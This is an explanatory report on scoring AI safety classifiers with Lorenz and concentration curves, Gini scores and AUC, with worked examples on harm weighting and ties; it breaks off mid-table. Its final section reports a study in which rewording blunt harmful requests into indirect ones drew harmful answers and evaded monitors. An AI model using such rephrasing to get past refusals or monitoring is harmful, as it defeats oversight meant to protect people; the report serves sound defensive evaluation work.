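# The area under Lorenz and concentration curves as a measure of how well a classifier ranks harmful requests

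## What do Lorenz and concentration curves show about a list of requests?

A safety classifier is a program that estimates the danger of a message to an AI model or of an action an AI agent proposes to take. Companies use these estimates to decide what to block and what to examine more closely. The area under the concentration curve is one way of scoring a classifier. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when the classifier's order, from most to least risky, reaches most of the harm early. Economists developed the concentration curve, and the older Lorenz curve it is related to, to study inequality in income and health. Actuaries and credit analysts later used both curves to test models that rank customers by risk. Applying the curves to AI requests borrows theory from those fields.

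Suppose a company offers an AI model to the public and receives 100,000 requests a day. A request is either a prompt that a user sends or an action that an agent proposes. Nearly all the requests are harmless, and the company has enough reviewers to look at 1,000. Its classifier gives every request a risk score. The company sorts the day's requests by that score, and the reviewers work down from the highest until they run out of time. Flagging a request means selecting it for blocking, a second check or human review. The review budget is the share of all requests that the company can flag, which is 1 percent here.

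A miss is a harmful request that the company fails to flag, and a false alarm is a harmless request that it flags. A false alarm takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time and may annoy a user. A miss can be far worse, but how much worse varies enormously, because help with a petty scam and help with a weapon both count as misses. Counting misses hides that difference, so each request needs a harm value, a non-negative number for how much harm one should expect it to cause. A harmless request has a harm value of 0, and a request at 60 counts for three times as much as a request at 20. The curves need these values as inputs, and obtaining them is a separate, hard problem.

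### From incomes to requests

In 1905 the American economist Max Lorenz published a way to plot how unevenly a population shares its wealth. For income, the curve ranks people from poorest to richest and shows the share of total income held by the poorest 10 percent, the poorest 20 percent, and so on up to everyone. The curve is a straight diagonal when all incomes are equal and falls below that diagonal when they are not. The Gini coefficient is the area between the curve and the diagonal, divided by the area of the whole triangle under the diagonal. It is 0 when all incomes are equal and close to 1 when one person in a large population has all the income.

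For a list of requests, the Lorenz curve plots the share of total harm that a given share of the requests accounts for. Economists start with the poorest people, but a reviewer wants to start with the worst requests, so the curves here run from the most harmful request to the least. Brauer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Gini Score under Ties and Case Weights*, reverse the order in the same way for insurance claims. This loses no information, because if the least harmful 90 percent of requests account for 40 percent of the harm, the worst 10 percent must account for the other 60 percent. It does move the curve from below the diagonal to above it, so inequality now makes the curve bulge upwards.

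Written out for n requests with harm values h₁ ≥ h₂ ≥ … ≥ hₙ, at least one of them above zero, the height of the Lorenz curve after the first k requests is

L(k/n) = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₖ) / (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ).

For example, ten requests might have harm values of 60, 20, 10, 5, 5 and five zeros, for a total of 100. The worst request holds 60 percent of the harm, the worst two hold 80 percent, the worst three 90 percent and the worst four 95 percent. The worst five hold all of it, so the curve is flat after the fifth request.

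Textbooks simplify the history of these tools. Lorenz was a graduate student when he published his diagram, and according to the HET Website, a reference site on the history of economics, he drew it with the axes the other way round. The name "Lorenz curve" comes from a 1912 textbook by Wilford King. The Gini coefficient is also usually dated to 1912. Ceriani and Verme (2012), in *The origins of the Gini index*, trace it to a book Corrado Gini published that year, in which they count thirteen formulations of it. Pellegrino (2024), in *The Gini coefficient*, finds only the mean difference in the 1912 book, which is the average gap between two values picked at random. He dates Gini's "concentration ratio" to 1914 and credits Gaetano Pietra with working out its exact link to the area in Lorenz's diagram in 1915. In Gini's 1914 paper, which Giorgi (2005) introduced to English readers in *Reasons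 for a translation*, "concentration curve" means what is now called the Lorenz curve.

We can quickly calculate the Gini coefficient from the mean difference, which is the average difference in harm value between two requests picked at random, where the same request can be picked twice. For the ten requests, the mean difference is 15 and the average harm value is 10. Dividing the mean difference by twice the average gives a Gini coefficient of 15/20, or 0.75. Gini's own ratio of 1914 leaves out the repeats and comes to 0.83, but the two versions agree on a long list. For comparison, Gini found 0.059 for the heart rates of 263 Native American men, 0.69 for the size of land holdings in the Australian state of Victoria and 0.93 for personal wealth in Denmark.

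The Gini coefficient describes how unequally harm is spread over the requests, and it does not depend on a classifier.

The coefficient is also easy to misread when most of the list is harmless. Gini showed in 1914 that adding people with nothing to a list raises the coefficient, and he gave the conversion formula. Among people in Victoria who left a taxable estate, the coefficient was 0.805; when he included the adults who died without leaving one, it was 0.928. The same happens in the example, where the coefficient is 0.5 among the five harmful requests and 0.75 among all ten. In the traffic of a real service, this effect could outweigh everything else that influences the coefficient. If one request in a thousand is harmful, and all the harmful requests are equally bad, the coefficient is already 0.999. A very high value across all traffic may therefore mean only that harm is rare. To find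 out whether a few of the harmful requests outweigh the rest, one has to leave out the harmless ones.

Coarse grading has the opposite effect. Pietra grouped the Victorian land holdings into fewer and fewer size classes and treated every holding in a class as the same size. The coefficient fell from 0.690 with thirty classes to 0.581 with four. A team that sorts requests into four grades of severity, and gives every request the average harm value of its grade, would likewise understate the inequality in its data.

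### The same plot in the classifier's order

A Lorenz curve requires the requests to be in the right order, which the company does not have. The concentration curve is the same plot with the requests in the order of the company's risk scores.

In the general definition that O'Donnell, O'Neill and colleagues (2016), in *conindex*, give, one variable sets the order and another variable is added up. Health economists are the heaviest users. They line people up by income and add up health, or illness, to see whether it falls mostly on the poor. With requests, the risk score sets the order and the harm value is added up. If g₁ is the harm value of the request with the highest risk score, g₂ that of the next, and so on, the height of the concentration curve after k requests is

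C(k/n) = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ) / (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ).

Insurance offers a closer parallel than health does. In *Model Selection Based on Lorenz and Concentration Curves, Gini Indices*, Denuit, Sznajder and Trufin (2019) sort policies by the premium that a pricing model proposes and plot the share of the losses that falls on each part of the portfolio. They start with the lowest premiums because the insurer must not overcharge low-risk customers, whom competitors will try to lure away. The company with the AI model cares about the other end of the list, which is one more reason to plot the worst requests first. Brauer and Wüthrich use this worst-first order and call the curve a "cumulative accuracy profile".

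An insurer charges the premium that its model calculates, so the amounts have to be right as well as the order, and Denuit and colleagues therefore use a second curve to check the amounts. They contrast this with credit scoring, where the lender needs only a ranking and a cut-off. A company that flags the top 1 percent of its requests also needs only these. Brauer and Wüthrich prove that the concentration curve stays the same under any change to the scores that keeps their order, so a classifier whose scores are all ten times too high has the same curve as one whose scores are right. The curve therefore suits a company that reviews a fixed number of requests better than one that flags every request above a fixed score, where an error in the level of the scores changes how many requests the reviewers receive.

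The other difference is that an insurer has claims data, while a company screening requests rarely has anything comparable. An insurer never observes the expected loss on a policy, but Denuit and colleagues show that in a large portfolio, the curve that adds up actual claims matches the curve that adds up expected losses. A company screening requests blocks some of the worst ones and seldom learns what users did with the answers it gave. Its harm values will therefore mostly be judgements, and the result about claims does not show that judgements can stand in for expected harm.

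The concentration curve can touch the Lorenz curve but never rise above it, because no k requests the company picks can contain more harm than the k worst ones. If the risk scores have nothing to do with harm, flagging 20 percent of the requests finds 20 percent of the harm on average, and the concentration curve runs close to the diagonal. If the classifier puts harmless requests at the top and dangerous ones at the bottom, the curve falls below the diagonal, which means the classifier does worse than picking requests at random.

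### Reading the curves at a budget

Suppose a classifier A ranks the ten requests so that their harm values, in order, are 20, 60, 0, 10, 5, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0. It has swapped the two most harmful requests and placed a harmless one third.

| Requests flagged | Perfect order: harm value | Perfect order: share of harm found | Classifier A: harm value | Classifier A: share of harm found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
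| 1 (10%) | 60 | 60% | 20 | 20% |
| 2 (20%) | 20 | 80% | 60 | 80% |
| 3 (30%) | 10 | 90% | 0 | 80% |
| 4 (40%) | 5 | 95% | 10 | 90% |
| 5 (50%) | 5 | 100% | 5 | 95% |
| 6 (60%) | 0 | 100% | 0 | 95% |
| 7 (70%) | 0 | 100% | 5 | 100% |
| 8 to 10 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

The capture at a given review budget is the share of total harm in the flagged requests, which is the height of the curve at that point. With a budget of 10 percent, the company can flag one request. Classifier A then captures 20 percent of the harm, while the perfect order would capture 60 percent. With a budget of 20 percent, A captures 80 percent, which is the most any order could capture, because it flags the two most harmful requests and their order within the flagged set doesn't affect the total.

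At the 10 percent budget, counting errors would not reveal the problem, because the perfect order and classifier A each flag one harmful request, miss four and raise no false alarms. But the requests missed under the perfect order total 40 units of harm, while those missed by classifier A total 80 because they include the request with 60 units.

Suppose classifier B ranks the same requests so that their harms, in order, are 60, 0, 0, 10, 20, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0. It ranks the most harmful request first, followed by two harmless ones. If the company flags 10 percent of requests, classifier B captures 60 percent of the harm and classifier A captures 20 percent. If it flags 20 percent, classifier B still captures 60 percent, but classifier A captures 80 percent. The two curves cross, so which classifier looks better depends on how many requests the company can flag. The company may not know that number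 when it chooses a classifier, and the number may change with the traffic or the number of reviewers.

Economists had the same difficulty when comparing income inequality. In the paper that Giorgi republished, Gini noted that when two countries' Lorenz curves cross, we cannot always tell which country is more unequal, and that Lorenz and King had both admitted this. He proposed comparing areas instead of curves, since two areas can always be put in order. Classifiers can be compared the same way, by measuring the area under each concentration curve and choosing the larger. But the classifier with the larger area may not be the best one to deploy when a few requests carry most of the harm and a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

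## How does the area become a score for a classifier?

To compute the area, we join the points of the concentration curve with straight lines and add up the strips underneath. Each request has a strip of width 1/n. The strip is a trapezoid, and its two sides are the heights of the curve just before and just after that request. With C(0) = 0 and k running from 1 to n, the sum is

area = (1/n) · Σ [C((k−1)/n) + C(k/n)] / 2.

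A shorter formula gives the same number and is easier to interpret. Consider one unit of harm in the request at place r of the classifier's order. It adds nothing to the curve before place r, half a strip at place r, and a full strip at each of the n − r places after it. Its contribution is (n − r + 1/2)/n, which equals 1 − (r − 1/2)/n. Averaging over all units of harm gives

area = 1 − (R − 1/2)/n,

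where R is the average place of a unit of harm, or in other words the mean rank of the requests weighted by harm value:

R = (1·g₁ + 2·g₂ + … + n·gₙ) / (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ).

In the perfect order of the ten requests, R is (60·1 + 20·2 + 10·3 + 5·4 + 5·5)/100 = 1.75, so the area is 0.875. For classifier A, R is 2.4 and the area is 0.81. For classifier B, R is 2.65 and the area is 0.785. A therefore scores higher, although B, unlike A, puts the most harmful request first.

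Wüthrich (2022), in *Model Selection with Gini Indices under Auto-Calibration*, derives the same identity for an unlimited population, with percentiles in place of ranks.

The identity also converts an area back into an average position, which is a useful check on areas that look impressive. On the company's list of 100,000 requests, an area of 0.97 means that the average unit of harm is about 3,000 places down, while the reviewers stop at 1,000.

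### The Gini score

Even the perfect order has an area below 1, because the curve needs a few requests to climb, and a random order already gets about 0.5. The Gini score puts the area on a scale between those two points:

Gini score = (area − 0.5) / (area of the perfect order − 0.5).

Classifier A scores 0.31/0.375, or about 0.83, and classifier B scores 0.285/0.375, or 0.76. A perfect order gets 1, a random order gets about 0, and the reverse of the perfect order gets −1.

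The denominator is half the Gini coefficient of the harm values, and that coefficient was 0.75 in this example. The denominator does not depend on the classifier, so it cannot change which of two classifiers scores higher on the same list, as Wüthrich points out. When nearly all requests are harmless, the coefficient is close to 1 and the Gini score is approximately 2·area − 1.

The Gini score also equals the total gap in harm value across correctly ordered pairs of requests, minus the total gap across wrongly ordered pairs, divided by the total gap across all pairs. To see why, suppose we subtract the lower-placed harm value from the higher-placed one in every pair and add up the results. This sum is the total gap in the correctly ordered pairs minus the total gap in the wrongly ordered pairs. A request at place r has n − r requests below it and r − 1 above it, so its harm value enters the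 sum n + 1 − 2r times. By the identity above, the sum is therefore proportional to 2·area − 1.

For the ten requests, the gaps add up to 750. Classifier A gets 65 of this wrong, 40 for putting the 20 before the 60 and 25 for the two harmless requests it places too high. It gets the other 685 right, so its score is (685 − 65)/750, which is again 0.83.

### The link to AUC

AUC is the chance that a random harmful request gets a higher risk score than a random harmless one. Suppose every harm value is either 0 or 1. Two requests then differ only if one is harmful and the other harmless, and the gap is always 1. The correctly ordered share of these pairs is the AUC, and the wrongly ordered share is 1 − AUC, so

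Gini score = AUC − (1 − AUC) = 2·AUC − 1.

Engelmann, Hayden and Tasche (2003), in *Measuring the Discriminative Power of Rating Systems*, prove this for credit ratings by comparing areas. An intermediate step in their proof is also useful. If p is the share of requests that are harmful, then

area = p/2 + (1 − p)·AUC.

The area depends on p, unlike the AUC and the Gini score of a yes-or-no label. If we treat the five harmful requests as equally bad, classifier A orders 21 of the 25 mixed pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.84. Its area is 0.67 because half the list is harmful. If only one request in a thousand were harmful, the same AUC would give an area of 0.84. Areas from test sets with different shares of harmful requests are therefore not comparable.

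When harm values are graded and very few requests are harmful, nearly every pair with a gap contains a harmless request, and the gap equals the harm value of the other request. The area is then close to an AUC that weights each harmful request by its harm value. On realistic traffic, this weighting accounts for almost all of the difference between the area and the ordinary AUC.

### Other names for the same construction

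Bankers draw this curve for borrowers and call it the cumulative accuracy profile. As Engelmann and colleagues describe it, borrowers are sorted from the worst rating to the best, and the curve plots the share of all defaulters found so far. The accuracy ratio is the area between this curve and the diagonal, divided by the same area for a perfect rating. This ratio is the Gini score when each borrower's default is recorded as 0 or 1. In marketing, the cumulative gains chart plots the share of eventual buyers against the share of customers contacted, starting with the highest scores.

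These versions usually count cases. In a bank's accuracy ratio, finding a small default counts as much as finding a huge one. To get the curve this report is about, one has to replace the 0s and 1s with amounts. The versions also use different scales. The best of the three models that Engelmann and colleagues tested on about 200,000 company balance sheets, with some 825 insolvencies, had an AUC of 0.81, which is an accuracy ratio of 0.62.

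Rank Graduation Accuracy, a more recent version, does use amounts. In *RGA*, Giudici and Raffinetti (2024) place the classifier's curve between the curves of the worst and best possible orders, so the measure is 0 for a reversed order, 0.5 for a random one and 1 for a perfect one. It equals (Gini score + 1)/2, and it equals the AUC when outcomes are yes or no. Across all pairs, it is the share of the total gap that the classifier orders correctly, which is 685/750 for classifier A. The safeai documentation page *Rank Graduation Accuracy* lists functions for the score and its curve.

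| Score | What it counts | Random order | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Harm values | about 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.785 |
| Gini score | Harm values | about 0 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Rank Graduation Accuracy | Harm values | about 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| AUC | Harmful or not | about 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy ratio | Harmful or not | about 0 | 0.68 | 0.36 |

A does better than B on all five measures, but B looks much worse in the last two rows, where it gets no extra credit for finding the request with 60 units of harm.

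Giudici and Raffinetti recommend their measure partly because outliers affect it less than they affect measures of squared error. This is true of the risk scores, because the measure uses only their order, so one extremely high score has a limited effect. But the measure uses the actual harm values, and pairs that include the request with a harm value of 60 make up 500 of the 750 units of gap.

When outcomes are grades such as "low", "medium" and "high", Giudici and Raffinetti replace them with ranks. Auricchio, Bernardelli and colleagues (2025) defend this kind of approach in *On Rank Graduation Metrics for High Dimensional Ordinal Data*, arguing that arbitrary numbers for ordered categories can distort the result. But for harmful requests, ranks also distort the result. With harm values, classifier A loses 40 units of gap for swapping the two worst requests and 20 for putting a harmless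 request third. If we replace the harm values with their ranks, and let tied requests share their average rank, it loses 1 unit for the swap and 12 for the harmless request. With ranks, the company doesn't have to invent numbers, but the score no longer reflects how much worse a weapon is than a petty scam.

### The best order a classifier can produce

A classifier doesn't have all the information that determines a harm value. It may have the text of a prompt, for example, but no information about who wrote it or why. The best it can do is estimate the average harm value of all requests with the same input, and sort by that average. We can call this average the expected harm of the request.

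Suppose the company can flag k requests. The harm it can expect to find is the sum of the expected harms of the requests it flags. If it leaves out a request with a higher expected harm than one it has flagged, swapping the two raises the sum, so the best choice is the k requests with the highest expected harm. This is true for every k, and going from k to k + 1 only adds one more request to the set, so ranking requests from highest to lowest expected harm is best at every budget. On average, no other order based on the same information has a higher curve at any point, though a worse order can come out ahead by luck on a short list.

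This matters for classifiers that estimate the probability that a request is harmful. Suppose one prompt has a 30 percent chance of having a harm value of 60, and another has a 90 percent chance of having a harm value of 5. Their expected harms are 18 and 4.5. A classifier that sorts by probability puts the 90 percent prompt first. That order is best for AUC, but the best order for the area puts the 30 percent prompt first because its expected harm is higher.

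Sorting by a score can also fail to use all the information in it. Engelmann and colleagues sorted companies by the change in their ratio of sales to assets and got an AUC of 58.6 percent for predicting insolvency. They then sorted the same companies by how much more common each value was among insolvent companies than among solvent ones, which amounts to sorting by the probability of insolvency. This raised the AUC to 61.3 percent.

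Wüthrich proves a stronger result for calibrated classifiers, in which each risk score equals the average harm value of the requests that receive it. Among these, the classifier whose scores are the expected harms has a higher Gini score than any other. Without calibration, other classifiers can tie with it, because doubling every score doesn't change the order. A calibrated classifier's concentration curve is also identical to the Lorenz curve of its risk scores, so the company could in principle draw the curve without any harm values. But it would need harm values to check whether the classifier is calibrated.

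Even the best order can fall far short of a Gini score of 1, because the score compares the classifier's order with that of someone who already knows each outcome. Brauer and Wüthrich fitted two models to French motor insurance data and tested them on 67,801 policies. The detailed model had a Gini score of 30.5 percent and the cruder one 10.8 percent. Most of the shortfall is due to chance, since no model can tell which careful driver will have an accident this year. A low Gini score therefore does not by itself show that the classifier is bad, because the harm may be hard to predict from the available information.

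### When the curves don't cross

If one classifier's curve lies on or above another's at every budget, it does at least as well on any sensible measure. "Sensible" here means that a unit of harm never earns less credit for coming earlier in the order. Let v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … ≥ vₙ be the rank weights, which say how much credit a unit of harm earns at each place, and let Gₖ be the total harm found in the first k requests. Then

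v₁g₁ + v₂g₂ + … + vₙgₙ = (v₁ − v₂)G₁ + (v₂ − v₃)G₂ + … + (vₙ₋₁ − vₙ)Gₙ₋₁ + vₙGₙ.

None of the brackets is negative, and Gₙ is the total harm on the list, which is the same for both classifiers. The classifier with the higher curve has the larger Gₖ at every k, so its score is at least as high as the other's. The area is the special case where the rank weight falls by the same amount, 1/n, at each place. In the discounted measures that search engineers use, the weight falls faster near the top.

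Two sensible measures can therefore rank two classifiers differently only if the classifiers' curves cross, as those of A and B do. B is 40 percentage points ahead after one request, but A is 20 points ahead after two, three and four requests and 5 points ahead after five. They are level from the sixth request on. The difference in area is the sum of A's leads minus B's lead, divided by ten, which puts A ahead by 2.5 points, or 0.025. A measure that put enough weight on the first place would score B higher.

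Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, report that two models' curves almost always cross in practice. When the curves of two calibrated models do not cross, the model with the better curve has lower or equal expected error under squared error and every other loss function suited to estimating averages. When the curves cross, the Gini score and these loss functions can rank the models differently, and Delong and Wüthrich advise choosing models by the loss functions. Their advice is for people who need accurate amounts, which a company with a fixed review budget does not. But the company still has to decide which part of the curve matters to it, and using the area means weighting all budgets equally. A separate objection is that this weighting may not reflect the harm done by misses and false alarms.

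### Tied scores

So far, every request has had its own place in the order. But a language model that gives each request a whole-number score from 1 to 5 would sort the company's 100,000 requests into only five groups. The order within each group is arbitrary, so the area depends on how the software handles these ties.

In *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves when the number of defaults*, Tasche (2009) shows that if a formula for AUC counts every tie as a correct ordering, a useless classifier gets 1/2 plus half the chance of a tie. A judge that spread requests evenly and at random over five scores would get 0.6, and one that gave every request the same score would get 1. The accuracy ratio of a perfect classifier can also rise above 1. Counting each tie as half correct fixes both problems and restores the relation between the accuracy ratio and AUC. Engelmann and colleagues compare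 this to tossing a coin when two borrowers have the same rating.

For graded harm values, the equivalent is to give every request in a pile the pile's average rank, which makes the curve a straight line across the pile. Brauer and Wüthrich prove that the area is the same if you sort each pile from most to least harmful, then from least to most harmful, and average the two areas.

Suppose a judge rounds classifier A's scores to three grades. The top grade holds the requests with harm values of 20, 60 and 0, the middle grade holds 10, 5, 0 and 5, and the bottom grade holds the other three harmless requests. The average ranks are 2, 5.5 and 9, so R is 2.7, the area is 0.78 and the Gini score is 0.75. The Gini score was 0.83 before rounding, and it should drop because rounding discards information. If the software sorts each grade with the most harmful request first instead of averaging their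 ranks, the Gini score rises to 0.95, and the classifier appears to improve even though information was lost.

Sorting tied observations in whichever order gives the highest score can reverse a comparison between two models. Brauer and Wüthrich simulated 20 observations from six levels of risk, with true averages of 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 and 10. Both models put the three highest levels in the same wrong order. One model ordered the three lowest correctly, while the other gave them all the same score and so was worse. With ties handled correctly, the Gini scores were 0.87 for the better model and 0.78 for the worse one. With the best-case order within each tie, they were 0.91 and 0.92, so the worse model scored higher. Brauer and Wüthrich warn that some standard software uses the best-case order.

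Another mistake is to average the outcomes within each pile and then treat each pile as a single observation. In a further example from Brauer and Wüthrich, a crude model splits eight outcomes into a low half and a high half. After averaging, only two observations remain, and the model ranks them correctly, so it gets a perfect score. Giudici and Raffinetti also average the outcomes within ties, but only for the classifier's curve. They compute the perfect order from the individual outcomes, which avoids the problem.

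Ties also make the capture at a budget uncertain. If the judge gives its top score to 3,000 requests and the reviewers can read only 1,000, the scores don't determine which 1,000 they read. Picking at random finds a third of the harm in those 3,000 on average, which is the height of the straight line at that point. So a judge with coarse scores may need a second score to break ties before the company can use it at a small budget.

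### Case weights

Some items on a list stand for more than others. For example, an insurer may have covered one customer for a month and another for a year. Brauer and Wüthrich handle this with case weights. The only change to the calculation is that each item moves the curve right in proportion to its weight, and up in proportion to its weight times its outcome.

A team testing a safety classifier needs case weights if its test set contains a higher proportion of harmful requests than real traffic does. Suppose the test set has 100 harmful and 900 harmless requests, while one request in a thousand is harmful in real traffic. Giving each harmful request a weight of 1 and each harmless request a weight of 111 restores the real proportions.

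The weights should not affect the sorting. Brauer and Wüthrich give the example of one company with 100 workers and a true accident rate of 1, and another with 1,000 workers and a true rate of 2. A model predicts rates of 1.75 for the first and 1.50 for the second, which is the wrong order. Multiplying each prediction by the number of workers before sorting gives 175 and 1,500, which puts the companies in the right order and hides the model's error. The team should likewise sort its requests by the risk score alone and use the weights only to draw the curve.

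## What harm value should each request or action carry?

The examples so far used invented harm values. A company has to assign real ones, and two teams that assign them differently can get different areas from the same classifier and requests. A team could record only whether a request is harmful, grade its severity, multiply its severity by the likelihood that someone carries out the harm, or estimate how much harm flagging the request would prevent. Each option needs more information than the one before. The last comes closest to measuring what the company gains by flagging a request.

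### Yes-or-no labels

Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, note that safety tests of language models usually report yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a model refused. Yes-or-no labels are easier to get right than grades of severity. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-5 label 1,250 prompts, its F1 score was 0.87 for telling harmful prompts from safe ones but averaged 0.75 across four grades of severity. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful items that are flagged.

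If requests carry only a yes-or-no label, however, the area ranks classifiers exactly as AUC does, and a request about a petty scam counts as much as one about a weapon. A prompt's label can also depend more on its wording than on its danger. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model two prompts that asked for the same details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. The model answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one.

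Yuan and colleagues therefore judge the response instead of the prompt, and grade how harmful it is. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7 percent of o3's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7 percent for the later GPT-5 Thinking. If every unsafe response had a harm value of 1, this difference would disappear.

### Turning severity grades into numbers

A severity grade ranks harms but doesn't measure how much worse one is than another. *Expected Harm* (Chen, Tam and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to grade prompts from 0 to 5, with common scams at 2 and threats to civilisation or the human species at 5. If a company used these grades as harm values, a threat to the species would count as only two and a half times as harmful as a common scam. On four widely used sets of harmful prompts, the average grade was between 2.2 and 2.4, with a standard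 deviation of about 0.5 or 0.6, so nearly all the prompts would have similar harm values.

Computing the area requires adding harm values, so every grade needs a number. Choosing the numbers means deciding how many scams are as bad as one weapon. Data on deaths or money lost can inform that decision, but someone still has to weigh one kind of loss against another. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) avoids the problem by scoring each answer by its worst fault, on the grounds that severity is "ordinal, not additive". This works for one answer, but the area depends on the total harm across a list of requests, which is a sum.

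The medical safety benchmark NOHARM offers one way to set harm values. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Three physicians rated each action that a system might recommend or leave out. A mild error counts as 1, a moderate error as 8 and a severe error as 24.

Wu and colleagues chose these weights to keep the ranking of AI models stable, not to estimate how much patients suffer. They tried many combinations and checked how far the ranking changed when they moved to neighbouring weights. They then took the lowest weights at which the rank correlation reached 0.95, meaning that about one pair of models in forty swaps places. The method is reasonable for that purpose, but it doesn't show that a severe error is three times as bad as a moderate one.

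An error counts as severe only if all three physicians call it severe. Otherwise it drops one grade, so a single dissenting physician can cut the harm value from 24 to 8. Wu and colleagues chose this strict voting rule because they consider severe ratings noisy.

Other teams choose quite different weights. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of AI triage for Nigerian primary care, uses 1, 2 and 4 for its three levels of severity. To see what the choice can do, suppose ten requests include one severe, two moderate and three mild harms, and the other four are harmless. Two classifiers rank them as follows:

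- Classifier C: moderate, moderate, mild, severe, mild, mild, then the four harmless requests.
- Classifier D: severe, harmless, moderate, mild, moderate, harmless, mild, mild, harmless, harmless.

| Weights for mild, moderate and severe | Area for C | Area for D |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 1, 8, 24 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

C has the larger area with weights of 1:2:3, but D does with 1:8:24. C puts the severe request three places further down the list than D does, but its ranks for the two moderate requests add up to five less than D's, as do its ranks for the three mild ones. D therefore has the larger area only if three times the severe weight exceeds five times the sum of the moderate and mild weights. If a mild harm counts as 1 and a moderate one as 2, the severe weight must be above 5 for D to have the larger area. A company may find it easier to decide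 whether a severe harm is more than five times as bad as a mild one than to choose an exact weight.

We can also check whether the choice of weights affects which classifier has the larger area. If the weights for mild, moderate and severe harm are w₁, w₂ and w₃, a request's harm value is w₁ if it is at least mild, plus w₂ − w₁ if it is at least moderate, plus w₃ − w₂ if it is severe. The area is therefore a weighted average of the areas for three yes-or-no labels: "at least mild", "at least moderate" and "severe". If one classifier has the higher AUC on all three labels, it has the larger area for any weights that rise with severity.

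In the example, C has the higher AUC for "at least mild" (1.00 against 0.71) and "at least moderate" (0.95 against 0.86), while D has the higher AUC for "severe" (1.00 against 0.67). The company can't choose between C and D without deciding how much worse a severe harm is than a mild or moderate one.

Some published rankings change little when the weights change. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of AI answers to questions about medical images, compares methods for deciding which answers to accept. The order of the methods on each dataset stayed the same under three weighting schemes, except for one swap between neighbours. *AI Harmonics* (2025) ranks categories of harm from AI, and randomly changing the order of the severity levels up to five times left its ranking almost unchanged. Neither result is about safety classifiers, and changing the order of severity levels does not test the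 effect of giving the top level far more weight.

### Severity times likelihood

A severe harm that almost nobody could carry out may have a low expected value. Chen and colleagues define

expected harm = severity × probability that the user carries out the harm, given the model's response.

They model the probability as falling with "execution cost", which covers the expertise, equipment, time and legal obstacles involved. A language model grades each harmful prompt on this from 1 to 5. Writing a threatening message is a 1, building custom malware with existing tools is a 3, and developing a biological weapon is a 5.

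Suppose a request for help with a nerve agent has a severity of 24 and a request for a phishing email has a severity of 8. If 1 percent of people asking about the nerve agent and 30 percent of those asking for the email would succeed, the expected harms are 0.24 and 2.4, so the phishing request is ten times worse. But if we set the nerve agent's severity at 100,000, its expected harm is 1,000 and the order reverses. Adding likelihood makes the choice of severity numbers matter more, because only a large enough severity can offset a low probability.

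The cost grades still have to be converted into probabilities, which could magnify small grading errors. On 115 prompts, Chen and colleagues' labelling model gave the same cost grade as people 68 percent of the time and was within one grade 96 percent of the time. That is good agreement for a five-point scale, but if each extra grade of cost made success ten times less likely, a one-grade error would make the harm value ten times too high or too low.

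A different problem with their severity grades is that they overstate the average harm of requests that mostly come from students or researchers. This is because the labelling model has instructions to choose the higher grade when in doubt, and to grade information with both good and bad uses by its worst-case potential. Those instructions may still suit a cautious content filter.

Yuan and colleagues combine severity and likelihood in a single grade instead of multiplying them. They grade moderate harm "low" if its likelihood is low and "moderate" if its likelihood is "non-trivial". They generally grade a response "high" if its worst case is highly severe, unless the harm is extremely unlikely. This avoids false precision, but the company still has to turn the grades into numbers.

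Likelihood also affects which requests belong in a test set. Chen and colleagues found that harmful prompts in two large collections of real conversations had average costs of 1.35 and 1.13, while the average for standard benchmarks was about 1.5 times as high. The harmful requests in those benchmarks are therefore harder to act on, on average, than those a classifier would receive in real use.

### The harm that flagging would prevent

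Flagging a request does little good if the AI model would have refused it anyway. The harm that flagging prevents is

preventable harm = expected harm without the flag − expected harm with the flag.

Hu and colleagues measured how much of the harm in a prompt carries over to the response. Trained annotators wrote 1,250 prompts covering sexual content, self-harm, hate and violence, at four severity levels, from safe to high. Hu and colleagues sent each prompt to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with content filters switched off, and annotators graded the prompts and responses separately. The response was less harmful than the prompt in 61 percent of cases, equally harmful in 36 percent and more harmful in 3 percent. Of the harmful prompts, 89.3 percent got a response that was less harmful than the prompt.

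Flagging every prompt above the "safe" grade would have caught 77 percent of the harmful responses, but only 13 percent of the flagged prompts led to one. Most of the harm values based on prompts would therefore have been too high. Some would have been too low, because 40 responses were worse than their prompts. Of those responses, 32 came from prompts graded safe, and 29 of the 32 were low severity and 3 were medium. The percentages don't describe real traffic, since the annotators wrote the prompts to cover all the grades.

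Responses are also harder to grade automatically. GPT-5's F1 score for telling harmful content from safe content fell from 0.87 on prompts to 0.31 on responses, partly because the model misclassified educational explanations as harmful. A company that switches from prompt labels to response labels may therefore need more human graders.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested what this means for classifiers. Karne took 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks and used a language model to write an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each, all with the same aim. Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT then responded eight times to each version. Karne counted a version as answered if at least one response complied. The model answered 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

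Requests could still draw harmful answers when worded more softly. The model refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in a softer form. For 297 of these, two independent graders both rated at least one answer harmful.

Karne set seven classifiers so that each flagged 1 percent of 10,000 harmless prompts. Four of them read the text of the request, while the two probes and Latent Guard read the AI model's internal activity. The results for the indirect versions were:

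| Classifier | AUC | Share of refused requests caught | Share of answered requests caught |
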